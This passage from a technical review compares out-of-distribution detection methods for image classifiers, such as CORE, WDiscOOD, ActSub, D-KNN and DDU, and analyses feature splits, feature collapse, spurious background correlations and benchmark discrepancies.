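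Yang and colleagues say that each class has its own residual direction. As support, they report that the cosine between an image's residual and its predicted class's typical direction was higher for ID images than for OOD images on all five networks, by 0.09 on average for the ResNet-50 and 0.33 for the Swin-B. This shows that the residual helps to detect OOD inputs, but not that the directions differ between classes, because ID images could also score higher if all the classes shared one typical direction. The convolutional networks' features are never negative, so their class means all point partly in the same direction, which may help explain why the gap is smaller on those networks. Measuring the angles between the typical directions, or scoring each image against a randomly chosen class, would show how specific the directions are to each class.

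If the directions do differ, CORE works because its residual contains information about the label. CORE tests whether the residual fits the class predicted from the logits. WDiscOOD's label-irrelevant score does not test this, since it uses one centre for all classes.

WDiscOOD and ActSub both give each part its own score, though they define the parts differently. Yang and colleagues nevertheless say that no existing method scores the residual separately, and neither method is among the sixteen in CORE's comparison. CORE and ActSub can be compared indirectly on a ResNet-50 because both studies report results for SCALE. On SSB-hard and NINCO, the near-OOD sets common to both studies, CORE averages about 2.8 points less than SCALE, while ActSub averages 2.9 points more. On iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, CORE leads SCALE by 0.7 points and ActSub leads it by 0.4. The comparison is approximate,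 because SCALE's near-OOD average is 77.8% in one study and 81.36% in the other.

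## Which part detects which inputs, and do the gains hold on other models?

Huang et al. and Zöngur et al. both propose that the label-predictive part detects near-OOD inputs and the label-irrelevant part detects far-OOD inputs. This rule fits some test sets well and fails on others. It is plausible because a new kind of animal, photographed like the known ones, should differ from them mainly in the ways the known classes differ from each other, while a house number should differ in many other ways too.

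### Results that fit the near/far rule

Huang and colleagues scored each part separately, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Part | SVHN (far) | CIFAR-100 (near) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned split, label-predictive | 96.14 | 90.46 |
| Learned split, label-irrelevant | 98.08 | 76.14 |
| PCA, top components | 94.59 | 90.20 |
| PCA, remaining components | 98.23 | 83.77 |

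Both splits follow the rule, but unevenly. In the learned split, the label-predictive part beats the label-irrelevant part by 14 points on CIFAR-100 and trails it by only 2 on SVHN, so it detects both sets well on its own. Adding the label-irrelevant score improves detection by 2.3 points on SVHN but reduces it by 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

They also tested the 110 OOD classes one at a time: ten digits from SVHN and 100 classes from CIFAR-100. For each class and each part, they measured how far the OOD scores lie from the CIFAR-10 scores, and they describe three patterns:

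- SVHN digits lie much further away in the label-irrelevant part, which detects them better.
- Streetcars lie close to CIFAR-10 in the label-predictive part because they resemble automobiles and trucks. Such classes are usually close in the label-irrelevant part too, and the label-predictive part still tends to do better.
- Sharks lie far away in both parts, and both detect them about equally well.

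Even a "near" dataset contains classes that either part can detect. The labels "near" and "far" describe whole datasets, but the part that detects best can vary from class to class.

These distances describe the results more than they explain them. Each is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores of ID and OOD inputs, which measures how much the two distributions differ. AUROC compares the same two sets of scores, so some agreement is inevitable, though the two measures sometimes disagree. In the label-predictive part, the distance is larger for CIFAR-100 (4.55) than for SVHN (3.75), yet AUROC is higher on SVHN.

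Zöngur and colleagues' method, ActSub, normally uses different scores for its two parts, but one of their tests applied the same cosine score to both. The high-influence part did better on near-OOD ImageNet sets, 70.18% to 67.51%, while the low-influence part was 16 points ahead on far-OOD sets. The rule holds again, but this time the choice of part matters much more for far-OOD inputs than for near-OOD ones.

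The choice of score can reverse that result. With SCALE instead of cosine similarity, the high-influence part did slightly better than the low-influence part even on far-OOD sets.

### Datasets that break the rule

Chen and colleagues compared the two parts of WDiscOOD by FPR95 on six OOD sets for ImageNet. The label-predictive part did better on SUN, Places and iNaturalist, and the label-irrelevant part did better on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Yang and colleagues class ImageNet-O as near and the other five as far. With that grouping, the rule that the label-predictive part is better on near sets and the label-irrelevant part is better on far sets holds only for Textures and OpenImage-O.

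Other methods divide these sets in almost the same way. The table shows how many points of AUROC three of them, ViM, CORE and NECO, gain on a ResNet-50 over their logit score alone. That score is energy for ViM and CORE and the largest logit for NECO. The ViM and NECO figures come from Peng and colleagues' results, and the CORE figures from Yang and colleagues'.

| OOD set | Better part in WDiscOOD | ViM | NECO | CORE |
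|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | Label-irrelevant | +28.6 | +35.2 | +17.9 |
| Textures | Label-irrelevant | +10.2 | +9.5 | +10.5 |
| OpenImage-O | Label-irrelevant | +1.6 | −9.9 | +2.8 |
| iNaturalist | Label-predictive | −3.4 | −21.6 | +3.9 |
| SUN | Label-predictive | −5.8 | −19.7 | +1.5 |
| Places | Label-predictive | −5.9 | −17.5 | +0.2 |

All three methods gain most on ImageNet-O and Textures. ViM loses to the energy score on exactly the three sets where WDiscOOD's label-predictive part does better. ActSub fits the same pattern, with its low-influence part leading by 9 points on Textures and its high-influence part leading by 7 points on iNaturalist, 9 on SUN and 13 on Places.

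The gains on ImageNet-O are the least certain because the two papers disagree on how well the energy score performs there. Peng and colleagues report 41.7% and Yang and colleagues report 75.0%, while their energy-score results on the other five sets differ by at most 2 points. A difference in images or preprocessing seems more likely than a difference in the network, since a different network should have affected the other sets too.

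The images' appearance may explain the pattern better than whether they are near or far. SUN and Places contain ordinary photographs of scenes, and iNaturalist of plants and animals. These resemble ImageNet photographs but show unfamiliar things, so they may differ mostly along the directions that separate the classes. Textures contains close-ups of surfaces, often without any object, which should differ along other directions too.

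ImageNet-O needs a different explanation because its images were chosen for being confidently labeled by a classifier. Their logits therefore look normal, and any remaining signal must come from something other than the logits. Results on OpenImage-O may be mixed because it covers a wide range of subjects.

The CIFAR-100 results from Yang and colleagues are a separate check. The figures are again the AUROC points that CORE gains over the energy score.

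| OOD set | Type | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet 40-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Far, house numbers | +6.0 | +9.8 |
| Textures | Far, surfaces | +5.7 | +13.8 |
| MNIST | Far, handwritten digits | +3.1 | +5.0 |
| iSUN | Far, scenes | +0.8 | +2.1 |
| Places365 | Far, scenes | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| LSUN | Far, scenes | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Near, objects | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near, objects | −1.8 | −1.8 |

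Among the far-OOD sets, the label-irrelevant part helps with digits and textures, but hardly at all with most scene photographs. A rule that fits these results better is that this part detects images that look unlike the training photographs, while the label-predictive part detects ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things, whether they are near-OOD or far-OOD.

This explanation came after the results and rests on a few datasets. CORE's residual also contains class information, so its gains are weaker evidence than ViM's. A direct test would be to change the style of scene photographs but not their content and see which part responds.

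D-KNN doesn't fit the pattern, since it gains on iNaturalist but loses on Textures and ImageNet-O. Peng and colleagues found the same on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss. But their baseline, an ordinary nearest-neighbour search, already uses the residual, so the comparison shows the effect of reweighting the parts, not of adding the residual to a score that lacked it.

### How much the second part adds

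Yang and colleagues tested CORE's two scores separately and together. The table gives average AUROC in percent over eight OOD sets, along with the correlation between the two scores among ID inputs and among OOD inputs.

| Network | Energy | Residual | Sum | Correlation, ID | Correlation, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Wide ResNet 40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
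| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The residual alone outperforms the energy score on all three ImageNet networks but does worse on both CIFAR-100 networks. Their sum outperforms the better of the two on all five networks, by 1.8 to 3.6 points.

Yang and colleagues attribute the residual's weaker results on CIFAR-100 to shorter feature vectors, which they say make the residual estimates noisier. This is doubtful, partly because they average 500 images per class to find each typical direction on CIFAR-100 but only about 13 on ImageNet. The Wide ResNet 40-2 also has the shortest vectors of the five networks (128 features, though the paper lists 640), yet its residual trails the energy score by only 0.9 points, compared with 5.0 on the ResNet-18.

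In ActSub, the benefit of adding a second score depends on the first. Multiplying the plain energy score by the low-influence score gives an average AUROC of 92.87% on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. Both scores contribute, since energy alone reaches 86.17% and the low-influence score alone reaches 89.90%.

When Zöngur and colleagues replace plain energy with SCALE on the high-influence part, that score alone beats its combination with the low-influence part's score on iNaturalist, SUN and Places, by 0.1 to 0.7 points, for both a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV2. The low-influence part helps only on Textures, where it adds 8.6 points for the ResNet-50 and 2.4 for the MobileNetV2. ActSub's higher average therefore depends on the test including images like those in Textures.

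### Sum, minimum or maximum

Suppose we standardise both scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID inputs, with lower scores suggesting a more OOD-like input. If the scores are normal and independent, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is −2.33 for their sum, −1.95 for their minimum and −0.76 for their maximum.

An input that scores −3 in one part and +3 in the other has a sum of 0, a minimum of −3 and a maximum of 3. Only the minimum rule flags it. An input that scores −1.5 in both parts has a sum of −3, and its minimum and maximum are both −1.5. The sum and maximum rules flag it, but the minimum rule does not.

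In CORE, the sum of the two parts' scores averages 84.9%, compared with 83.8% for a soft minimum (a smooth version of the minimum) and 82.7% for the maximum. The sum is best on all five networks. Yang and colleagues say the sum works like a logical "or", flagging an input if either score is low. The minimum fits that description better, because in a sum a high score in one part can offset a low score in the other. Since the sum does better, many OOD inputs probably look mildly unusual in both parts.

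CORE standardises its two scores before adding them. Energy usually lies between 5 and 30, and a cosine between −1 and 1, so energy would dominate an unscaled sum. Without standardisation, CORE's average falls from 84.9% to 82.1%. Rescaling each score by its minimum and maximum instead of standardising it gives 84.7%.

After standardisation, the exact weight on energy matters little between 0.3 and 0.7, where the average stays between 84.1% and 84.9%. The average drops by 2.4 points at weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Chen and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.01 to 100 for WDiscOOD on a ResNet-50. The combination beat either part alone over a wide range of weights, and AUROC fell at the smallest and largest weights.

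ActSub multiplies its two scores, so with an exponent of 1, a 10% drop in either score lowers the product by 10%, even if one score often varies that much among ID inputs and the other rarely does. The exponent has to correct for this difference, and Zöngur and colleagues acknowledge that its best value can differ between networks.

### Which rules need OOD validation data

A weight tuned on OOD examples can work well on similar images but less well on unanticipated kinds. The methods differ in whether they need OOD examples.

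| Method | How the scores combine | OOD examples for the weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned split | Equally weighted sum of distances | No |
| CORE | Equally weighted sum of standardised scores | No |
| D-KNN | Equally weighted sum of standardised distances | No |
| WDiscOOD | Sum with a weight of 5 or 1, depending on the network | Unclear |
| ActSub | Product with a tuned exponent | Probably |

ViM also needs none, because it computes its weight from training images.

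WDiscOOD sets the weight according to the number of features but doesn't explain how the values 5 and 1 were chosen. Someone with a new network would have to guess the weight or tune it on OOD examples. ActSub searches for the exponent on a validation split. That split presumably contains some OOD images, because ID images alone can't show which exponent detects OOD inputs best.

D-KNN's default of equal weighting needs no tuning, but it may still suit the particular test sets used. The best weights on CIFAR-10 lie between 0.4 and 0.6, with equal weighting in the middle. On ImageNet, equal weighting is at the edge of the best range.

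### Right angles do not imply independence

Yang and colleagues argue that CORE's two scores fail roughly independently because they come from orthogonal parts of the features. But two parts of each image's feature vector can be orthogonal and still vary together across images, so orthogonality alone doesn't establish statistical independence.

Suppose a network has two features, and both equal the photograph's contrast. A photograph with a contrast of 2 has the features (2, 2), which split into (2, 0) and (0, 2). Another with a contrast of 5 splits into (5, 0) and (0, 5). The two parts are always orthogonal, but they are also perfectly correlated because their lengths are always equal.

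Several of these methods scale features to length one, which makes the two parts dependent in another way. Their squared lengths must add up to 1, so one part can grow only if the other shrinks.

CORE's energy score also depends on the residual, through the logits of the other classes, so the relationship between the two scores has to be measured. Yang and colleagues cite modest correlations of 0.30 for the ResNet-18 with SVHN and 0.40 for the ResNet-50 with ImageNet-O, which aren't evidence that the scores are independent.

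Those two figures may also overstate the correlation among OOD inputs, which matters more because a detector misses an OOD input when both scores look normal. If the figures pool ID and OOD inputs, some of the correlation arises because both scores tend to be higher for ID inputs. Among OOD inputs alone, the correlation in the table above ranges from 0.05 to 0.30.

Adding a second score helps less when it is correlated with the first. If two normally distributed scores each have an AUROC of 77%, their sum reaches about 85% when they are uncorrelated and about 81% when their correlation is 0.4. The Wide ResNet is close to the second case. Its two scores have AUROCs of 77.2% and 76.3%, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.30, and their sum reaches 80.8%.

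Low correlation doesn't guarantee a large gain, though. Combining the scores helps most on the Wide ResNet, where they are most correlated, and least on the ResNet-18, where they are almost uncorrelated. The difference in quality between the scores seems to matter more. They perform almost equally well on the Wide ResNet but are 5 points apart on the ResNet-18, where the weaker score adds more noise.

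ComboOOD is a more extreme case, with a correlation of −0.06 between its two scores on the ResNet-18 with SVHN. Yang and colleagues dismiss this as an artefact because ComboOOD's Mahalanobis score is no better than guessing on SVHN. Yet ComboOOD reaches 97.9% on that dataset, compared with 89.5% for CORE, so the correlation between two scores is a poor guide to how well they will work together.

### The same methods on two versions of ResNet-50

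WDiscOOD has an average AUROC of 87.23% on a ResNet-50 in Chen and colleagues' own tests, but only 70.7% in Peng and colleagues' comparison. The energy score has a higher average in Peng and colleagues' comparison, at 80.5% versus 49.84%. The two use nearly the same test sets, but Peng and colleagues add NINCO. Leaving NINCO out hardly changes their averages, as this table for the six shared sets shows.

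| Score | Chen and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.84 | 74.0 |
| Energy | 49.84 | 79.3 |
| ReAct | 27.56 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 84.91 | 83.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.53 | 83.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.64 | 67.9 |
| WDiscOOD | 87.23 | 70.0 |

On Textures, for example, the energy score reaches 86.6% in Peng and colleagues' results but only 48.60% in Chen and colleagues'. The most likely cause is that the two papers used different weights for the same architecture, but this is an inference because neither paper specifies its weights.

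Zöngur and colleagues took their ResNet-50 from torchvision, PyTorch's library of vision models, as did Yang and colleagues. Their energy scores on Textures are 85.99% and 84.9%, so both probably used the same version as Peng and colleagues.

A faulty reimplementation of WDiscOOD is a less likely explanation, because plain Mahalanobis distance drops by 19 points between the two papers, slightly more than WDiscOOD's 17. Yang and colleagues' Mahalanobis results average 67.0% on these six sets, close to the 67.9% in the table.

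Changing the weights reverses WDiscOOD's advantage over logit scores. It leads the energy score by 37 points in one paper and trails it by 9 in the other. It beats plain Mahalanobis distance in both papers, by 0.6 points in Chen and colleagues' tests and by 2.1 in Peng and colleagues', where it leads on every set. The evidence therefore supports the whitened split as a small improvement to Mahalanobis distance, but not as a generally better detector than the logits.

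WDiscOOD loses about 30 points on each of SUN, Places and iNaturalist, but almost nothing on Textures, and it gains 7 points on ImageNet-O. The label-predictive part had done better than the label-irrelevant part on the three sets with large losses, so it may work much less well on the other version of the network. Separate scores for each part would show whether it does.

### Why the energy score can fail by itself

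Maximum softmax probability scores almost the same in both papers, so the classifier in Chen and colleagues' tests still has useful logits. Using its largest logit as the score gives 70.31%, about 20 points higher than the energy score. This gap is odd because the energy score is usually close to the largest logit.

The two can diverge when all the logits are small and there are many classes. Suppose an ID image has a top logit of 5 and the other 999 logits are 0. The energy score is

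$$\log\left(e^5 + 999\right) \approx 7.05$$

An OOD image has a top logit of only 4, but its other logits are 0.5. Its energy score is

$$\log\left(e^4 + 999\,e^{0.5}\right) \approx 7.44$$

The OOD image now looks more familiar by energy, even though its largest logit and its maximum softmax probability (3% compared with 13%) are both lower. Energy sums over all 1,000 classes, and the other 999 together outweigh the top one.

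A training recipe that keeps logits small could therefore ruin the energy score while the network still classifies well. Comparing the two networks' logits would show whether this happened. The problem would also affect methods that combine energy with a residual, although ViM still reaches 84.91% on this network because it relies mostly on its residual.

### Gains on other networks

D-KNN outperforms an ordinary nearest-neighbour search on three networks that Peng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100. Average AUROC rises from 91.5% to 93.7% on a Wide ResNet 28-10, from 94.6% to 96.2% on a DenseNet-101 and from 85.9% to 86.6% on a ResNet-18. They conclude that higher-capacity networks gain more, but FPR95 falls more on the ResNet-18 (6.2 points) than on the DenseNet (5.8 points), which they count as the higher-capacity network.

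The gain also depends on the training loss. On ImageNet, D-KNN raises the AUROC of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 83.9% to 85.2%. For a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, AUROC rises only from 90.0% to 90.1%, although FPR95 still falls by 2.5 points. Contrastive training without D-KNN improves AUROC much more, from 83.9% to 90.0%.

WDiscOOD's gains also depend on which layer provides the features. SupCon and CLIP both pass their features through a further layer to produce a shorter embedding, which the training loss compares. On SupCon's embedding, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 87.22% for WDiscOOD and 86.61% for plain Mahalanobis distance. On CLIP's embedding, WDiscOOD has a lower AUROC than Mahalanobis distance (63.26% compared with 67.83%) but a better FPR95. Both methods do better on the features from before the further layer, where WDiscOOD outperforms Mahalanobis distance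 on both encoders.

NECO improved on the largest logit with a ViT-B/16, but on Peng and colleagues' ResNet-50 its average AUROC is 75.0%, compared with 80.4% for the largest logit. It does better on Textures and ImageNet-O but worse on the other five sets. A method that does well on one architecture therefore still needs testing on the network that will use it, with both textures and ordinary photographs among the OOD inputs.

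## When can no split of the features help?

Every split described so far divides z. If a network gives an OOD image the same z as an in-distribution image, every part of z is also the same, and no score computed from those parts can distinguish the two images. Other OOD inputs change z, but a split may put the change in the wrong part, or the change may look exactly like a harmless one.

### When the network discards the difference

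Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and showed it dogs. The network classified the three classes with 95% accuracy, which required it to tell cats from vehicles but not from other animals. In a plot of the first two principal components, the dogs almost completely overlapped with the cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

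This failure, called feature collapse, occurs when the network maps OOD inputs to places where ID features already lie. Cross-entropy does nothing to prevent this, because it only rewards features that help separate the known classes. Feature collapse differs from neural collapse, in which the training features of each class gather at one point.

The plot covers only two of 512 directions, so cats and dogs may still differ in some of the others. A single distance would dilute that difference, and a split could help detect it. A split can't help if no difference remains in any of the 512 directions.

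Test accuracy alone cannot reveal the collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this with two small networks trained on the same two-class toy data. They classify equally well, but only one shows the collapse.

### Networks that preserve distances

One proposed remedy is to train the feature extractor f so that it roughly preserves distances between images:

$$K_L\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \le K_U\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

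The lower bound keeps the features of different images apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in an image from causing large changes in its features. A function that satisfies both bounds is bi-Lipschitz.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, encourage this property with residual layers and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. A residual layer maps h to h + g(h), as in Huang and colleagues' invertible map. If g shrinks every distance to at most c times its original size, with c below 1, the triangle inequality gives

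$$(1-c)\lVert h-h'\rVert \le \lVert h+g(h)-h'-g(h')\rVert \le (1+c)\lVert h-h'\rVert$$

So a single layer can't map two different inputs to the same output. After training, Mukhoti and colleagues' method, DDU, fits a Gaussian to each class, with its own mean and covariance, and uses the total density at z as the OOD score. The table shows their AUROCs in percent for a Wide ResNet 28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. SNGP is an earlier method that also uses spectral normalisation, and the ensemble averages the predictions of five ordinary networks.

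| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 94.56 | 88.89 | 88.11 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.13 | 89.97 |
| DDU | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
| Ensemble | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 |

DDU uses a single network and does about as well as the ensemble. But its comparison with energy changes both the network and the score, so it doesn't show how much the distance constraint contributes. Huang and colleagues used the same architecture and mention no distance constraint. Their learned split did about half a point better than DDU on SVHN and 1.4 points worse on CIFAR-100, so a better score on an ordinary network can come close to DDU's results.

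Mukhoti and colleagues also compare architectures, with ImageNet as the ID set and ImageNet-O as the OOD set. Their density score reached 59.44% on a ResNet-50 and 51.73% on a VGG-16, an older network without residual connections. They take the difference as support for the constraint, but the two networks also differ in other ways, and 59.44% is still a poor result.

The guarantee is also weak. With c = 0.9, the inequality allows each residual block to shrink a difference to a tenth of its size, so the twelve blocks of a Wide ResNet 28-10 could shrink it by a factor of 10¹². For the whole network, K_L has to be zero, because a CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers and z has 640, and no continuous map from the larger space to the smaller one can give every input a different z.

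Later work found further gaps:

- *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) points out that SNGP normalises only the convolutions. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of features, can undo the limit. In trained ResNets, some of these layers stretched differences up to about twelvefold. If g contains such a layer, c may exceed 1, and the lower bound then guarantees nothing.
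- *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) uses a penalty on the network's gradient instead. The penalty worked in practice, but the paper calls its own explanation speculative, because the network could respond strongly to some changes in the image and still ignore others.
- *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that small Lipschitz constants make collapse worse, because they concentrate the features around their mean.

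The last argument is incomplete. Dividing all the features by ten makes the Lipschitz constant ten times smaller and concentrates the features, but leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged. Detection depends on whether OOD inputs move closer to the ID features relative to the spread of those features.

A more basic problem is which distance to preserve. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that spectral normalisation corresponds to Euclidean distance between inputs, which for images is the distance between pixel values. Brightening a whole photograph changes every pixel, while replacing a cat's face with a dog's changes relatively few, so if a network preserved pixel distances, its features would change more with the brightness than with the new animal.

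Training on more varied data seems a better remedy, since a network that has to recognize many things keeps more features. Li and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the usual 1,000. FPR95 fell from 77.4% with a ResNet-50 to 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on 142 million unlabeled images. Some of the gains from pretraining may come from having seen the OOD classes before. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, and Li and colleagues saw AUROC jump for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

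### Features that are indistinguishable or irrelevant

Even when z contains the difference between ID and OOD inputs, a detector has to use the features that show it. Li and colleagues call features indistinguishable when feature collapse makes ID and OOD inputs overlap in z. They call features irrelevant when those features don't help to separate ID inputs from a particular kind of OOD input but still add noise to the score.

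To measure the first problem, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on both ID and OOD features and tested it on new images from the same datasets. They treat its remaining error as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's AUROC stayed below 95% even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2.

A nonlinear detector can outperform a linear classifier on the same features. Suppose ID features form a round cloud in ten dimensions, and OOD features form a cloud with the same centre but three times the standard deviation. A linear classifier does no better than chance, while distance from the centre gives an AUROC of about 99.9%. The remaining 5 points are therefore an estimate of what z has lost, and a more flexible oracle might recover some of them.

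To measure the second problem, Li and colleagues gave Mahalanobis distance some knowledge of the OOD data:

1. Run PCA on the ID and OOD features together.
2. Keep the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance on those components alone.
4. Report the number of components with the highest AUROC on that OOD set.

This raised AUROC by an average of more than 10 points compared with the distance on all the features, across two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For the transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the linear oracle.

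Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment on twelve models, from a ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14 DINOv2. For each model, they took the best of six ordinary detectors: plain and relative Mahalanobis distance, maximum softmax probability, the largest logit, energy and ViM. On iNaturalist and Textures, the distance on oracle-chosen features consistently beat the best of the six. On ImageNet-OOD, it closed much of the gap between the best of the six and the linear oracle. They show the individual margins in charts and give no average for the twelve models.

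The gain may come from using OOD data to find the right directions, or from keeping fewer components, which removes noise however they are chosen. Huang and colleagues found their top PCA components without any OOD data, and these beat the full distance by 14 points on CIFAR-100. Running PCA on ID features alone, with the same four component counts, would separate the two effects.

In another test by Li and colleagues, the choice of OOD data did matter. On a ViT-S/16, the 32 components found with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist clearly worse.

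### What this means for a split made in advance

If we knew the density of z for both ID and OOD inputs, ranking inputs by the ratio p_ID(z)/p_OOD(z) would give the best possible AUROC. But the training data only let us estimate p_ID(z). In place of p_OOD(z), splitting the features relies on a guess about whether OOD inputs will differ from ID inputs in the label-predictive part of z or in the label-irrelevant part.

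The 128-dimensional example shows how much this guess can recover. A shift of 5 standard deviations gave an AUROC of about 84% with the full distance. If we knew the exact axis and direction of the shift, measuring the input along that axis alone would give

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt2}\right) \approx 99.98\%$$

For the label-predictive shift, the split comes close to the oracle because only ten axes remain in that part. Huang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.13% there. They measured only 84.41% for the label-irrelevant shift, because noise from 117 other axes still partly masks it. In real networks the label-irrelevant part often has hundreds of dimensions or more, so the split can't achieve most of the oracle's advantage there.

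Li and colleagues' results therefore show that no fixed choice of directions is best for every OOD set. They don't show that a split is useless, because the oracle uses information that no ordinary detector has. A split can still beat the unsplit distance on the inputs its designer expects.

These results weaken the case for any universal way of combining the parts. Li and colleagues added standardised Mahalanobis and softmax scores. The sum helped some models on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently beat its simpler rivals either. This fits the pattern that the label-irrelevant part helps most with textures and least with ordinary photographs.

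Even the best scaling of the directions may depend on the OOD set. On a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the within-class covariance in Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which undoes the whitening. The Gaussian model fitted ImageNet worse at each step, yet detection of ImageNet-OOD kept improving. But in Chen and colleagues' tests on other OOD sets, whitening improved detection on a ResNet-50 by 6 points.

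If some OOD inputs are available in advance, they can be used to choose feature directions or to train an extra class for "anything else". This may not help much with other kinds of OOD input. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The model put bottles and cans in the extra class but did not do so reliably for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

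An apparent limit can come from an error in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) also measures a gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors, on a different group of tests. But it traces one very low AUROC, 32.6%, to a benchmark that had put a class from the training set among the OOD images. The detector had correctly treated those images as familiar, and correcting the protocol raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

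### Backgrounds that predict the label

A feature can predict the label in the training set without being part of what defines the class. If most photographs of waterbirds show water, a classifier can use the water to recognize the birds. A photograph of a boat on a lake then has one of the features the classifier uses to recognize waterbirds. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming et al., 2022) found that detection gets much worse as such a correlation in the training set becomes stronger.

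All the methods for splitting z are vulnerable to this because they define class information statistically. Suppose one feature is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, and there are equally many waterbirds and landbirds. If 90% of each group appears on its usual background, the class means are 0.8 and −0.8. The between-class variance is 0.64 and the within-class variance is 0.36, so the Fisher ratio is 1.78. At 70% the ratio falls to 0.19, and at 50% it is zero. The feature therefore moves from the label-predictive part to the label-irrelevant part as fewer of the training photographs show birds on their usual background.

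A perfect split would not solve this, because its definition sends any background that predicts the label to the label-predictive part.

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) change the classifier instead. They call the background a nuisance and test detection on OOD inputs that share it with the training data, such as pictures of water or land with no bird. They also use coloured digits, where colour is the nuisance, and photographs of celebrities, where the label is hair colour and the nuisance is gender.

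Their first step is to reweight the training images. With y for the label and n for the nuisance, each image gets the weight

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid n)}$$

In the 90% example, a waterbird on water has a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and a waterbird on land has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The first group makes up 45% of the images and the second 5%, so each now contributes a quarter of the total weight. In the weighted data, the background no longer predicts the label, and its Fisher ratio is zero.

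Reweighting doesn't remove the background from the features z, so it can still add noise to a distance computed from them. For detectors that use features, Zhang and Ranganath therefore add a penalty on I(n; z, y), the information that the features and the label y together give about the nuisance n, which here is the background. By the chain rule, this equals I(n; y) + I(n; z | y). Reweighting makes the first term zero, so the penalty removes information about the background within each class. On the original data, the penalty would also remove class information that correlates with the background.

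The table shows AUROC in percent for the energy score on the bird images at a correlation of 0.7, with standard errors over four runs. Group DRO, which trains on the worst-performing group of images, did best of the five existing methods compared, all of which aim to make classifiers robust to new settings.

| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.14 ± 1.55 |
| Group DRO | 82.94 ± 2.29 |
| Reweighting | 86.86 ± 1.59 |

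Zhang and Ranganath call the 4.7-point gain statistically significant. It is about 2.1 standard errors of the difference, which is borderline with four runs per method if the runs are independent. The evidence that reweighting helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps, because reweighting also improved detection with maximum softmax probability on their other tasks.

Results for Mahalanobis distance were less consistent. Reweighting with the penalty generally helped, but not on the coloured digits. Results on the celebrity data varied widely between runs at the stronger correlation. The penalty left some information about the nuisance in the features. The new training generally did not worsen detection of OOD inputs with unfamiliar backgrounds or colours.

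The main drawback is that someone has to name the nuisance in advance, though a rough description can be enough. For the bird images, using the outer border of each photograph in place of the true background label gave similar results. For unknown nuisances, *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes adjusting the typical feature vector of each class after training, which needs no extra data.

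Such methods depend on exceptions in the training set. If every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, the images and labels alone couldn't show whether "waterbird" refers to the bird or to the water. Finding out would take outside knowledge or new photographs.

### New classes and new lighting

The label-irrelevant part reacts to unfamiliar inputs that the logits miss, but it also reacts to known classes photographed in a new way. Researchers distinguish semantic shift, where the class is new, from covariate shift, where the class is known but the lighting, camera or style has changed.

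Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Semantic or Covariate?* that the training classes determine which features are label-predictive and which are label-irrelevant. If a classifier has separate classes for collies, huskies and chihuahuas, then a beagle differs from them in features the classifier has learned to use. If all dogs form one class, the features that separate breeds are no more relevant to the label than lighting is.

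They define the semantic space as the span of the differences between class means, and the covariate space as the rest of the feature space. LDA finds the same division on whitened features. They then prove that, for a linear classifier and spherical Gaussian classes, two groups of inputs with the same mean in the semantic space produce identical distributions of outputs.

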